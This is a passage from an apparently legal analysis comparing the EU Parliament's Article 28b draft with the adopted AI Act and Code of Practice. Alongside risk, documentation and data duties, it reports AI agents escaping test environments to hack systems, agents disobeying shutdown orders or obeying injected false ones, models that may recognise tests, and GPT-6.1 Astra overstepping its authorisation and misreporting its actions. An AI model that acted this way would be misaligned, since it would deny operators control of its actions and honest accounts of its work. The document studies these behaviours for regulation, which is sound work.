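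The list works less well for ordinary harms. A model that rates older job applicants slightly too low may affect many more people than one that can answer some chemistry questions. But small models have the same bias, so it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, as the definition of systemic risk requires. Parliament's text would still have required the developer to look for this bias. The adopted Act leaves that to the maker of the hiring tool, who cannot retrain the model.

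A capability alone is not a risk. Many chemists know how to make poisons, but very few use them to harm anyone. The Code therefore requires scenarios that specify who uses the model, with what skills and tools, against whom, and what stops them. These scenarios stand in for the specific purpose that the model lacks. For example, a developer can test a scenario in which an amateur with an ordinary laptop attacks a water company. The Code also tells developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software into which customers will build the model and the computing power available when it runs.

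But the developer chooses the scenarios and their level of detail. It can miss a route to harm that no one has thought of, and its estimate of how many amateurs would try is partly a guess. Two careful companies could run the same tests on the same model and reach different answers, whereas Article 9 would at least require them to agree on the product's intended purpose.

Information from downstream fills part of the gap. Signatories monitor their models after release through user feedback, reports of misuse and outside research, and must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including some with few safeguards. This information shows how people use a model, but it arrives after release, when some of the harm may already have happened. It is most limited for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot see what people do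 with copies on their own machines. The developer also cannot withdraw those copies.

### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose Alder, the language model in the earlier comparison, turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders can use this to repair programs, and attackers can use it to break into them.

Alder's developer has no duty under Article 9 because Alder is not a high-risk system. The customer that makes the CV-ranking tool does have to manage risks, but Alder's ability to find software flaws does not affect how the tool ranks applicants. Another customer builds a tool that checks companies' own code. That customer would normally have no Article 9 duty either, because Annex III does not list code checking. Even if it had one, it would assess the risks of missed flaws, false alarms and customers uploading someone else's program, which it could address by asking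 for proof of ownership. It would not assess what Alder can do outside the tool. Every Article 9 assessment could therefore omit the model's most dangerous ability.

Under Parliament's text, the developer would have to consider foreseeable risks to health and democracy, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and election systems. Before training, it could decide how much material on computer intrusion to include. Later it could train the model to refuse requests for working attacks, have outside security experts test it, and limit access for unknown customers. Some risk would remain, because finding a flaw is the same task whether the person asking wants to repair it or exploit it. The developer would document the remaining risk and could then release Alder.

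Under the Code, cyber offence is in the catalogue, so the developer cannot skip it. It needs tiers, and could write something like this:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find common flaws in small programs | Ordinary monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | Find unknown flaws in widely used software | Refusal of attack requests; identity checks for wider access |
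| 3 | Break into most simulated company networks without human help | Release only to vetted defenders |

If "most" means at least half of 40 simulated networks and Alder breaks into 14 (35%), it falls below tier 3. But with only 40 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 50%, and the testers may not have found the best way to instruct the model. If the developer's safety margin meant that the strictest safeguards began at 30%, Alder would be released only to vetted defenders. Without a margin, it would go on general sale with tier 2 safeguards.

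The Code therefore covers the dangerous ability and attaches consequences to it. But the developer chooses every number in this example except Alder's score. A rival that set its threshold at 80% could sell an equally capable model to anyone, unless the AI Office objected to its reasons.

### Harm before release

Some harm happens before there is a release to assess. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. The people harmed in such cases are not customers or users of the model and may never have heard of it.

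People disagree about how to describe the hazard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, one of which concerns a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration and played down misaligned goals, an account it later walked back. If a faulty test set-up was the cause, the developer needs better laboratory procedures. If the model pursued aims its developer did not want, better containment during testing only postpones the problem. A competent risk assessment would have to cover both possibilities.

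EU law probably did not require such an assessment before the tests. Article 2(8) of the adopted Act excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes from a simulation is not taking part in a planned trial. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar pre-market exclusion.

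Parliament's text would not clearly have solved this. Its risk duty covered development, but developers would have had to comply only by the time they put the model on the market or into service. A developer would have had to account for a test that went wrong, but only when it came to sell the model. If it never sold the model or put it into service, it would never have had to comply. A recital also proposed excluding systems developed solely for scientific research.

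Article 55 provides better arguments for covering models before release, because it expressly includes risks that stem from "development". A legislator who wanted to regulate only the finished product would have had no reason to include that word. Signatories to the *Code of Practice* also agree to assess risks across the whole model lifecycle, including development before release, to decide whether development should continue, and to report serious incidents from any stage. A company may also have to give the AI Office its Framework before release, because the Framework is due four weeks after the company notifies the Commission of the model or two weeks before launch, whichever comes first.

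However, the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act and cannot extend the Act to activities the Act excludes. One can reconcile the two provisions by treating the duty as retrospective, so that once a model is on the market, its provider must have dealt with the risks of its development. On that reading, the AI Office could require a company to explain an escape during testing if the company later released the model. The Office would have a good case for acting sooner if the agent ran on a version of a model already on sale, or if the company was using an unreleased model to build its products, since the exception for internal use is narrow. It would have little legal basis for acting against a company that trained a model, tested it carelessly and never released it.

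Ordinary laws against hacking and rules on compensation still apply, but they mostly take effect after the damage is done. Company policies may not prevent that damage either. Calvin also objects that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### How good the assessments are

Because developers set their own criteria, the law depends heavily on whether they assess their models well and report the results accurately. The evidence so far is about voluntary policies and reports, mostly from one company.

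The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared eight developers against measures in the Code, including the one on release decisions. It lists a published framework for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Such a comparison is useful for finding missing commitments, but it does not show how well companies apply their frameworks.

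METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to testing the assessments themselves. One of these reports assessed the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the people using it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence in that report "generally clearly represented", with some places where more analysis would help.

In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a report arguing that the same model posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how much the model could do. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

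METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. This matters for a legal duty to assess risk. A regulator who accepted the report would have been right only by luck, because the model was safe enough but the assessment did not show it.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for known chemical and biological threats rose after the discovery that a gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed at the company for eleven months. The earlier rating had evidently been too favourable. The commentary also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had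 saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

The hardest dispute was about the threshold for Anthropic's promise of stronger security and internal monitoring. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that the company had promised to have these in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. The public version of the August report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

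METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a separate assessment as of October, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, too wide to settle whether the rate had doubled. In a securities filing five days after the review was published, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

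The Code's safety margins are meant for this situation. A company that had promised to act at an estimate of 1.5, to be reasonably sure of acting before 2, would have had no reason to dispute the estimate's second decimal place.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrower access for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

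Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access depends on company policy, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The AI Office has stronger rights, since signatories must send it their Frameworks and Model Reports, but using those rights properly takes a lot of work. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on the acceleration question, or 44 researcher-weeks if all four worked full time.

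## Design requirements and data governance

In point (c) of Article 28b(2), the European Parliament proposed that every foundation model achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. Developers would have had to assess those levels by appropriate methods, such as evaluation with independent experts and extensive testing from the concept stage onwards. Unlike Parliament's risk duty, which concerned dangers a developer could foresee, this requirement would have applied whether or not anyone had identified a particular danger.

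### The six properties

Article 28b names the properties without defining them. The table gives their usual meanings in AI research, one way to test each, and the closest duty for high-risk systems.

| Property | Meaning | A possible test | Closest high-risk duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the model does its tasks | Scores on exams, coding problems and other benchmarks | Accuracy (Article 15) |
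| Predictability | Whether it behaves as its developer expects, including when someone rewords a request | Share of questions it answers the same way in several wordings | Robustness and consistent performance (Article 15) |
| Interpretability | How far people can work out why it gave an output | Alter a part of the model that supposedly handles a concept and see whether the output changes as predicted | Overseers' ability to interpret the output (Article 14) |
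| Corrigibility | Whether it lets authorised people correct, change or stop it | Interrupt it in the middle of a task with an order to stop | Power to override or stop the system (Article 14) |
| Safety | Whether it avoids causing harm | Rate of harmful answers under adversarial testing | None in Articles 14 or 15; risk management (Article 9) |
| Cybersecurity | How well it resists theft, tampering and manipulation | Attempted break-ins; hostile instructions hidden in documents | Cybersecurity (Article 15) |

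A model can do well on one property and badly on a closely related one. Suppose Alder, the language model in the earlier examples, answers 90% of questions correctly in any single wording. If its errors in different wordings are independent, it will get a question right in all five of its wordings only 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. If it fails on the same questions in every wording, the figure stays at 90%. An ordinary benchmark uses one wording, so it gives both versions of Alder the same score.

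### What high-risk systems owe

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to enable the people who supervise a system in use to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. These supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

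The stop button on a CV-ranking tool does not require a corrigible model. It can be an ordinary software switch that works whatever the model is doing, and a ranking has no effect until an employer acts on it. Corrigibility matters more when the model works as an agent. If someone cuts the power while an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new server, half the records may be left in the wrong place. The operator needs the agent to accept the order to stop and bring the job to an orderly end.

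Article 15 also requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the vagueness did not originate with Parliament. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare the accuracy of their systems in the instructions, while the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, object that the article contains no metrics or acceptability thresholds. They suggest that a provider first decide which aspect of performance must stay stable, and against which disturbances. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks many harmless videos. A shop may prefer a camera system that raises false alarms to one that misses thieves.

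The maker of a hiring tool can answer both questions. The tool's rankings should stay the same when an applicant changes the layout of a CV, and should change when the applicant adds a relevant qualification. Alder's developer would have to answer them for every use. Some standard checks also lack a baseline when applied to a general-purpose model. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) catalogues verification methods including drift detection, which looks for changes in the data a system receives. A sudden rise in CVs from a new profession is drift for a hiring tool, but a general-purpose model has no normal mix of requests that holds for all its customers.

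Cybersecurity also means different things for a system and a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that Article 15 focuses more on whether a deployed system resists manipulation than on theft or copying of the underlying model. A thief who copies Alder's parameters does no direct damage to the hiring tool, but can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

### Suitable data from the web

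Point (b) of Parliament's list would have required developers to use only datasets subject to "appropriate data governance measures for foundation models", including checks on the suitability of sources and possible bias, with appropriate mitigation. The high-risk rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, is much more detailed. It requires practices that cover the data's origin, preparation and labelling, the assumptions about what the data measure, and any gaps. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". Parliament kept the checks on sources and bias but dropped these standards for the data themselves.

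It also dropped the purpose, which makes "suitable" hard to apply. For text from much of the web, "suitable" could mean that the developer obtained it lawfully, that it covers the languages and people the model will serve, or that it doesn't teach the model to do harm. These aims can conflict. A model that moderates a forum has to recognise racist abuse, even though it shouldn't imitate it. A filter that deletes every page containing a slur will also delete pages where the people targeted by the slur discuss it, so the corpus will represent them less well.

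Nobody can check such a corpus by reading it, so developers have to use software and samples. Fifteen trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, which would take one person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A sample is good enough to estimate how much of the text is in Maltese, but it is nearly useless for finding rare, dangerous material. If one page in a million contains instructions for making a pathogen, a corpus of 10 billion pages has 10,000 such pages, but a random sample of 10,000 pages has only about a 1% chance of including one.

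*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) turns part of Article 10 into automatic tests. One averages a toxicity score over the sentences in the training data. The other finds words for sensitive groups and measures whether the surrounding text is positive or negative. Both require access to the data, which outside researchers lack for most commercial models. An alternative is to test the finished model, for example by asking Alder to rate CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This can reveal a bias whatever its source, but it doesn't show which data to remove.

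Detecting bias may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, whose use EU law restricts. The July 2026 amendments moved the exception for bias detection out of Article 10. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also extended the legal basis for some of this work.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that model developers should govern their data, because nobody can do this "at the system level alone". The argument is strong for pre-training data, which the maker of a hiring tool never sees. Article 10 does not clearly cover that data. If the toolmaker only writes instructions for Alder, it could claim the lighter rule for systems built without training a model, under which only its test data must meet the criteria. A regulator could reply that the tool depends on a trained model, but the company would then be answerable for data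 it cannot inspect.

The adopted Act requires model developers only to describe their data. Under Prighter's *Annex XI* text, they must explain in the technical documentation how they obtained and selected the data and, where applicable, how they detected unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

### What the adopted Act kept

For systemic-risk models, Article 55 kept requirements for evaluation, adversarial testing and cybersecurity. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets an "adequate level" only for cybersecurity. The evaluation duty is to test the model and deal with systemic risks, whereas Parliament wanted the model to reach a certain quality. A developer therefore meets its evaluation duty if it tests Alder thoroughly, finds it erratic and reasonably concludes that this creates no systemic risk.

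The adopted duties for models include no direct equivalent of the requirements for performance, predictability, interpretability and corrigibility. Article 7, on changes to the list of high-risk uses, does use the word "corrigible", but to describe how easily people can correct or reverse the *outcome* of using a system.

Much of the substance returned through the Code of Practice, as part of risk assessment. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists unreliable performance, misalignment with human intent and the ability to evade human oversight among the sources of risk that signatories should consider. METR's template, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to a definition of incorrigibility. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025),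 appropriate mitigations can include filtering the training data and ensuring a transparent chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

The Code addresses predictability mainly through documentation. It provides for a description of how the developer intends its model to behave, and GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes criteria for judging these descriptions, such as whether they include all significant intended behaviours. The description is useful because a developer can't show that a model behaves as intended without first writing down the intended behaviour. But even if the description is complete, the model may often depart from it.

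### What tests could measure in 2024

COMPL-AI was an early attempt to measure such properties against the adopted Act. Guldimann and colleagues grouped existing benchmarks under the Act's ethical principles and ran them on 12 language models. They tested robustness by paraphrasing exam questions or adding spelling errors to them, and tested resistance to attack by using prompts written to override a model's instructions. Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all models did poorly on diversity and fairness. Those models are now old, so the gaps in the test suite matter more than the scores.

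There was no test of corrigibility, for which the researchers found neither a clear technical definition nor a measurable benchmark. They also found no adequate tools for explaining a language model's answers. In place of interpretability they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

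expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)

Suppose Alder is 90% confident in 600 of 1,000 answers and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident in the other 400 and gets 65% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This figure helps a user decide when to trust Alder, but it is a poor substitute for interpretability, because even a perfectly calibrated model could base its rankings on applicants' surnames.

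### Reasons and refusals: results from 2025 and 2026

Models' written reasoning provides some newer evidence on interpretability. In an experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), three language models had to write code that passed a series of tests, while another model checked their output for signs of cheating and attempts to disguise their reasoning. The paper cites evidence that models could not yet disguise their reasoning without extra help. If that remains true, a monitor can learn a good deal from a chain of thought without understanding the network that produced it.

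However, the written reasons are often missing. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents stop when told to, and classified the reasons they gave for carrying on. On one set of software tasks, agents gave no justification in 52% of the responses in which they disobeyed. The paper also cautions that a stated reason does not establish why the agent actually continued.

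They mainly studied whether models obey shutdown orders, and measurement of this has improved a great deal since COMPL-AI. The researchers record an agent working on a task, cut the record at a chosen point, and insert an order to stop, such as a notice that the token budget is nearly used up. The model then stops, postpones, refuses or simply carries on. It can also check a digital signature to see whether the order comes from its authorised operator. The team tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources, with six kinds of order at ten points in each task, or 63,000 tests in total.

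Models disobeyed in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the source of the tasks. In a smaller experiment, the team removed the signature check. In another, also without the check, the team hid false stop orders in files and query results that the agents read while working. The agents were supposed to ignore these orders. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

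| Model | Disobeyed real order, signature check available | Disobeyed real order, no check | Obeyed false order, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

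Without a way to check who was giving the order, the models that stopped most readily for their operator also tended to stop for an impostor. The signature check helped a lot, but some agents confirmed that an order was genuine and still kept working. An "appropriate level" of corrigibility would therefore need at least two numbers, one for how often a model stops for its operator and one for how often it stops for an impostor. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) similarly tests which of twelve models accept correction from ordinary users without being exploitable.

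For two of the three sources in these tests, the models saw a recorded history and none of their commands ran, so the results show how a model answers a stop order but not what it would do over the following hour. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Outside judges recognised tests built from real developers' conversations significantly less often than those built from benchmarks.

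Developers can also design for corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports that language models showed much less incorrigible behaviour when prompted with a goal modified to make them accept updates.

### A good model that nobody can explain

Suppose Alder scores well on every benchmark, behaves consistently and withstands expert attackers, but nobody can fully explain how it reaches its conclusions. Point (c) lists interpretability alongside the other properties, so on a literal reading, excellent security cannot make up for a lack of it. However, it is difficult to decide what level of interpretability is appropriate.

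"Appropriate" plainly did not mean a full explanation, because that would have banned every large language model, and the text set out conditions for selling them. Judged by the state of the art, Alder could pass if its developer had used the best available methods and recorded what they failed to explain. A developer that had not tried those methods would fail, even with an identical model.

That duty would be sensible but weaker than its wording suggests, and the missing explanation would still matter. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that someone thought to test. If Alder behaved well because it recognised the tests, its good scores would be misleading, and inspecting its reasoning might be the only way to find out before release.

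Alder's opacity does not in itself break any rule under the adopted Act. Its developer must still assess whether the model might evade oversight or pursue unintended aims, and under the Code it must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests. The maker of a hiring tool has the narrower problem of ensuring that its customers can interpret a ranking, as Article 14 requires, given the interpretation tools available. It might do this by showing how the ranking changes when someone removes a qualification or an employment gap from a CV, even though Alder's inner workings remain obscure.

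### Are unmeasurable duties empty?

If a duty cannot be measured, companies cannot know whether they have complied and regulators cannot prove a breach. Critics can point out that careless developers would then produce the same reports as careful ones for less money. In October 2024, sixteen months after Parliament's vote, COMPL-AI still had no test for corrigibility and only a proxy measure for interpretability. Even the established high-risk duties have this problem. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a list of questions for makers of hiring tools, asks what numerical threshold counts as an appropriate level of robustness and leaves the provider to find the answer.

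An open-ended duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without a new law. Parliament planned for this by requiring developers to consider "the latest assessment and measurement methods". It also let the Commission write common specifications if the standards bodies refused the work or took too long. A numerical test fixed in 2023 would have been one that today's models could easily pass, and it would have had to leave out corrigibility. By late 2026, a developer that had never tested whether its agent stops on command would struggle to call its methods state of the art.

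This argument is persuasive for corrigibility, but the shutdown results expose a weakness in it. Qwen disobeyed 0.9% of real orders on one set of tasks with the signature check, and 47.5% on another set without it. A developer free to choose its own test could report either figure. Better methods make a duty stricter only if someone with authority decides which ones developers must use. Tamponi and colleagues propose a public collection of tests and good practice for particular uses, which providers could add to as methods change. That would help, although developers would need some protection from changing requirements, especially for models they have already released for download and cannot alter.

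The objection is stronger for interpretability, because there is still no agreed scale for judging whether a model is interpretable enough. A duty to use and document the available methods would have some effect, since a regulator can check whether a developer has complied. Also requiring an appropriate level of interpretability would add little for now.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also withhold a model under its own standard. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying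 within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

These failings bear on several of the properties in Parliament's text. An agent that exceeds its instructions is less predictable and harder to correct, and one that misreports its actions deprives people of an obvious way to understand them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on "model laziness", including a tendency to give up on hard tasks, but that this was not enough. OpenAI thus did not let better performance make up for worse control, and a literal reading of Article 28b would also have ruled out that trade-off.

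The decision is good evidence that a company can test for such properties and hold back a valuable product because of the results, but it is much less useful as a model for a legal standard. Jain said Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, however, the original report did not identify the evaluations. Without knowing the tests and the pass marks, another developer could not apply the same standard to its own model.

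## Documentation for regulators and downstream developers

Under the AI Act, regulators use technical documentation to check whether a company has complied, and companies that build products on someone else's model use it to meet their own duties. Parliament's Article 28b would have required one set of documents for both purposes, whereas the adopted Act requires a separate set for each.

The main reader of a high-risk system's documentation is the regulator. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the maker of a high-risk system, such as a CV-ranking tool, must write the documentation before sale, in a form that lets national authorities and any outside assessor judge whether the system meets the requirements. Start-ups and other smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up.

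The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes two sets of documents for general-purpose models. The developer keeps one for the AI Office and national authorities, which may request it. The developer makes the other available to companies that "intend to integrate" the model into their own systems, so a company can ask for the information before committing to a model.

### What the maker of a hiring tool cannot find out

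Suppose a twelve-person firm builds a CV-ranking tool on Alder, the language model in the earlier examples, which it accesses through an API. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the firm's documentation must contain. The firm must describe any pre-trained system it took from someone else and how it used or modified that system. It must also report the tool's accuracy for particular groups of people, its potentially discriminatory impacts and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. Where relevant, it must describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected it.

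The firm can do a good deal of this by testing the finished tool, for example with pairs of near-identical CVs. But there are things about Alder that it cannot see from outside:

- whether the CVs in its tests were also in Alder's training data;
- which languages and occupations the training data covered poorly;
- how Alder's developer looked for bias, and what it found;
- whether the developer has changed the model behind the API since the last test.

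Overlap between training and test data can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose the firm tests its tool on 1,000 publicly available CVs with known correct ratings, and the tool gets 900 right. If 400 of those CVs were in Alder's training data and the tool rated 396 of them correctly, it got only 504 of the other 600 right. Its error rate on unfamiliar CVs is then 16%, compared with 10% on the full test. The firm could pay for new CVs to test on, but it would first have to suspect a problem. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 AI companies and found that none adequately disclosed this kind of overlap.

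Knowing the gaps in the training data would help the firm decide what to test first. With 24 official EU languages, 50 occupations and four age groups, there are 4,800 combinations. Testing each on 100 CVs would take 480,000 CVs, more than a firm of twelve people will test. If the developer says that Alder was trained on little Estonian text, the firm can start with Estonian.

### What the documents must contain

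Point (e) of the European Parliament's list required "extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use", so that downstream providers could comply with their own duties. The developer also had to keep this documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release. Parliament did not specify what the documentation should contain, though it did list items for the model's entry in the public register. A regulator would therefore have had to judge whether the documentation helped a company like the hiring firm enough for it to comply. This test is sensible, but a developer with thousands of customers would find it hard to apply in advance.

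The adopted Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation in annexes. The table compares Annex IV with the two annexes for models, Annex XI (from the copy on Better Regulation's website) and *Annex XII* (from the European Commission's page).

| Subject | Annex IV: high-risk systems, for authorities | Annex XI: models, for authorities | Annex XII: models, for downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
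| Use | Intended purpose and the people the system is meant for | Intended tasks, suitable types of system, acceptable use policies | Same as Annex XI |
| Design | General logic, main design choices and assumptions | Architecture, number of parameters, training methods, main design choices | Architecture, number of parameters, technical means of integration, maximum size of inputs and outputs |
| Data | Origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning | Type, origin, amount, selection and curation; methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias | Type, origin and curation |
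| Computation | Resources used to develop, train and test the system | Training compute, training time and energy consumption | No entry |
| Testing | Signed and dated test reports, accuracy for particular groups, potentially discriminatory impacts | For systemic-risk models, detailed evaluation methods and results, and any adversarial testing | No entry |
| Risk management | Description of the Article 9 system and the monitoring plan | No separate entry | No entry |

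Article 53 requires the documentation for authorities to include evaluation results for every model, so regulators can see some test results even for models without systemic risk.

Annex XII gives the hiring firm the number of parameters, which it can hardly use, but leaves out evaluation results and bias tests, which it needs for its own documentation. In their 2024 analysis of the adopted Act, Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models and found that most were disclosures, usually of the same information to governments and downstream providers. The differences between what the two groups receive still affect the hiring firm a great deal.

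Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page also mentions downstream providers' duties under other regulations. If Alder's developer knows that the model underrates people with career breaks, it could not easily justify withholding that limitation from a firm that ranks job applicants. It is less clear whether the developer must look for such a bias. Annex XI requires documentation of bias-detection methods only "where applicable", and a developer that has none has little to document.

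The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. According to its transparency chapter, published in July (European Commission, 2025), that chapter covers Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to all models, while the safety and security chapter covers the extra documentation for systemic-risk models. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced a single form that marks each item as intended for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities.

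Signatories must also tell downstream providers whom to contact. Kennedys, a law firm, notes that signatories have at most 14 days to answer a request for the information needed to understand the model. It adds that the AI Office may ask for a model's documentation to assess a high-risk system that another company built on it. Officials could learn of a weakness in Alder that the hiring firm, which is responsible for the tool, could not have discovered.

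Signatories to the Code keep every earlier version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains. These records matter most in disputes. An applicant whom the tool rejected in 2028 might sue in 2031, after Alder's developer has replaced that version of the model, and the hiring firm would need to show what it could have known at the time. Parliament would have legally required every foundation-model developer to keep documentation for ten years, but Article 53 sets no period and the Code binds only its signatories.

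Small firms may also struggle to get useful information because they have little bargaining power. Parliament tried to address this in Article 28a, on contracts for tools and components in high-risk systems. Unfair terms that a supplier imposed on a small company or start-up would not have been binding. One example of an unfair term was a clause letting only the supplier decide whether its technical documentation met the contract. Article 53 has no such protection, so a small firm would have to rely on the AI Office or on general contract law.

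### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts open-source models from both sets of documents. To qualify, a developer must use a free licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 28b had no such exemption.

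There are good practical reasons to exempt open models from Annex XII. Much of the required information is already public, and a small team of volunteers cannot answer questions from thousands of strangers. An open model also lets the hiring firm keep a fixed copy that nobody will change without its knowledge, and run as many tests as it can afford. But the firm cannot recover the training data from the parameters, or learn from them what the developer tested.

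That missing record helps explain why systemic-risk models lose the exemption. A regulator has to check how developers evaluated these models and dealt with the risks, and a download of the model doesn't provide that information. The consequences of a mistake are also worse, since the developer cannot recall copies that other people have made. Under Recital 104 of the Act, openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse these models. Alder's developer would still have to write all the documentation if it released the model openly, because Alder's training compute is above the threshold.

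Some developers may wrongly assume that they are exempt from documenting their models. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, note that uploading a model to Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, is not enough to qualify for the exemption, because the licence must also allow unrestricted use. They cite an earlier finding that only 37.8% of models there declare a licence in machine-readable form. On this reading, a company that publishes its model's parameters but forbids certain uses would have to document the model like any other.

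### The Stanford study of June 2023

The day after Parliament adopted its position, Stanford researchers Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), an early measurement of how far developers already met it. They found 22 requirements for foundation-model providers in Parliament's text and selected the 12 that outsiders could assess from public information: three on data, two on computing resources, four on the model and three on deployment. They graded ten providers, each on its flagship model, from 0 to 4 on every requirement, for a maximum total of 48.

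The two lead researchers first scored every provider separately, using a written scale for each requirement, and the whole team then settled the final scores in discussion. The separate scores had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. This statistic measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

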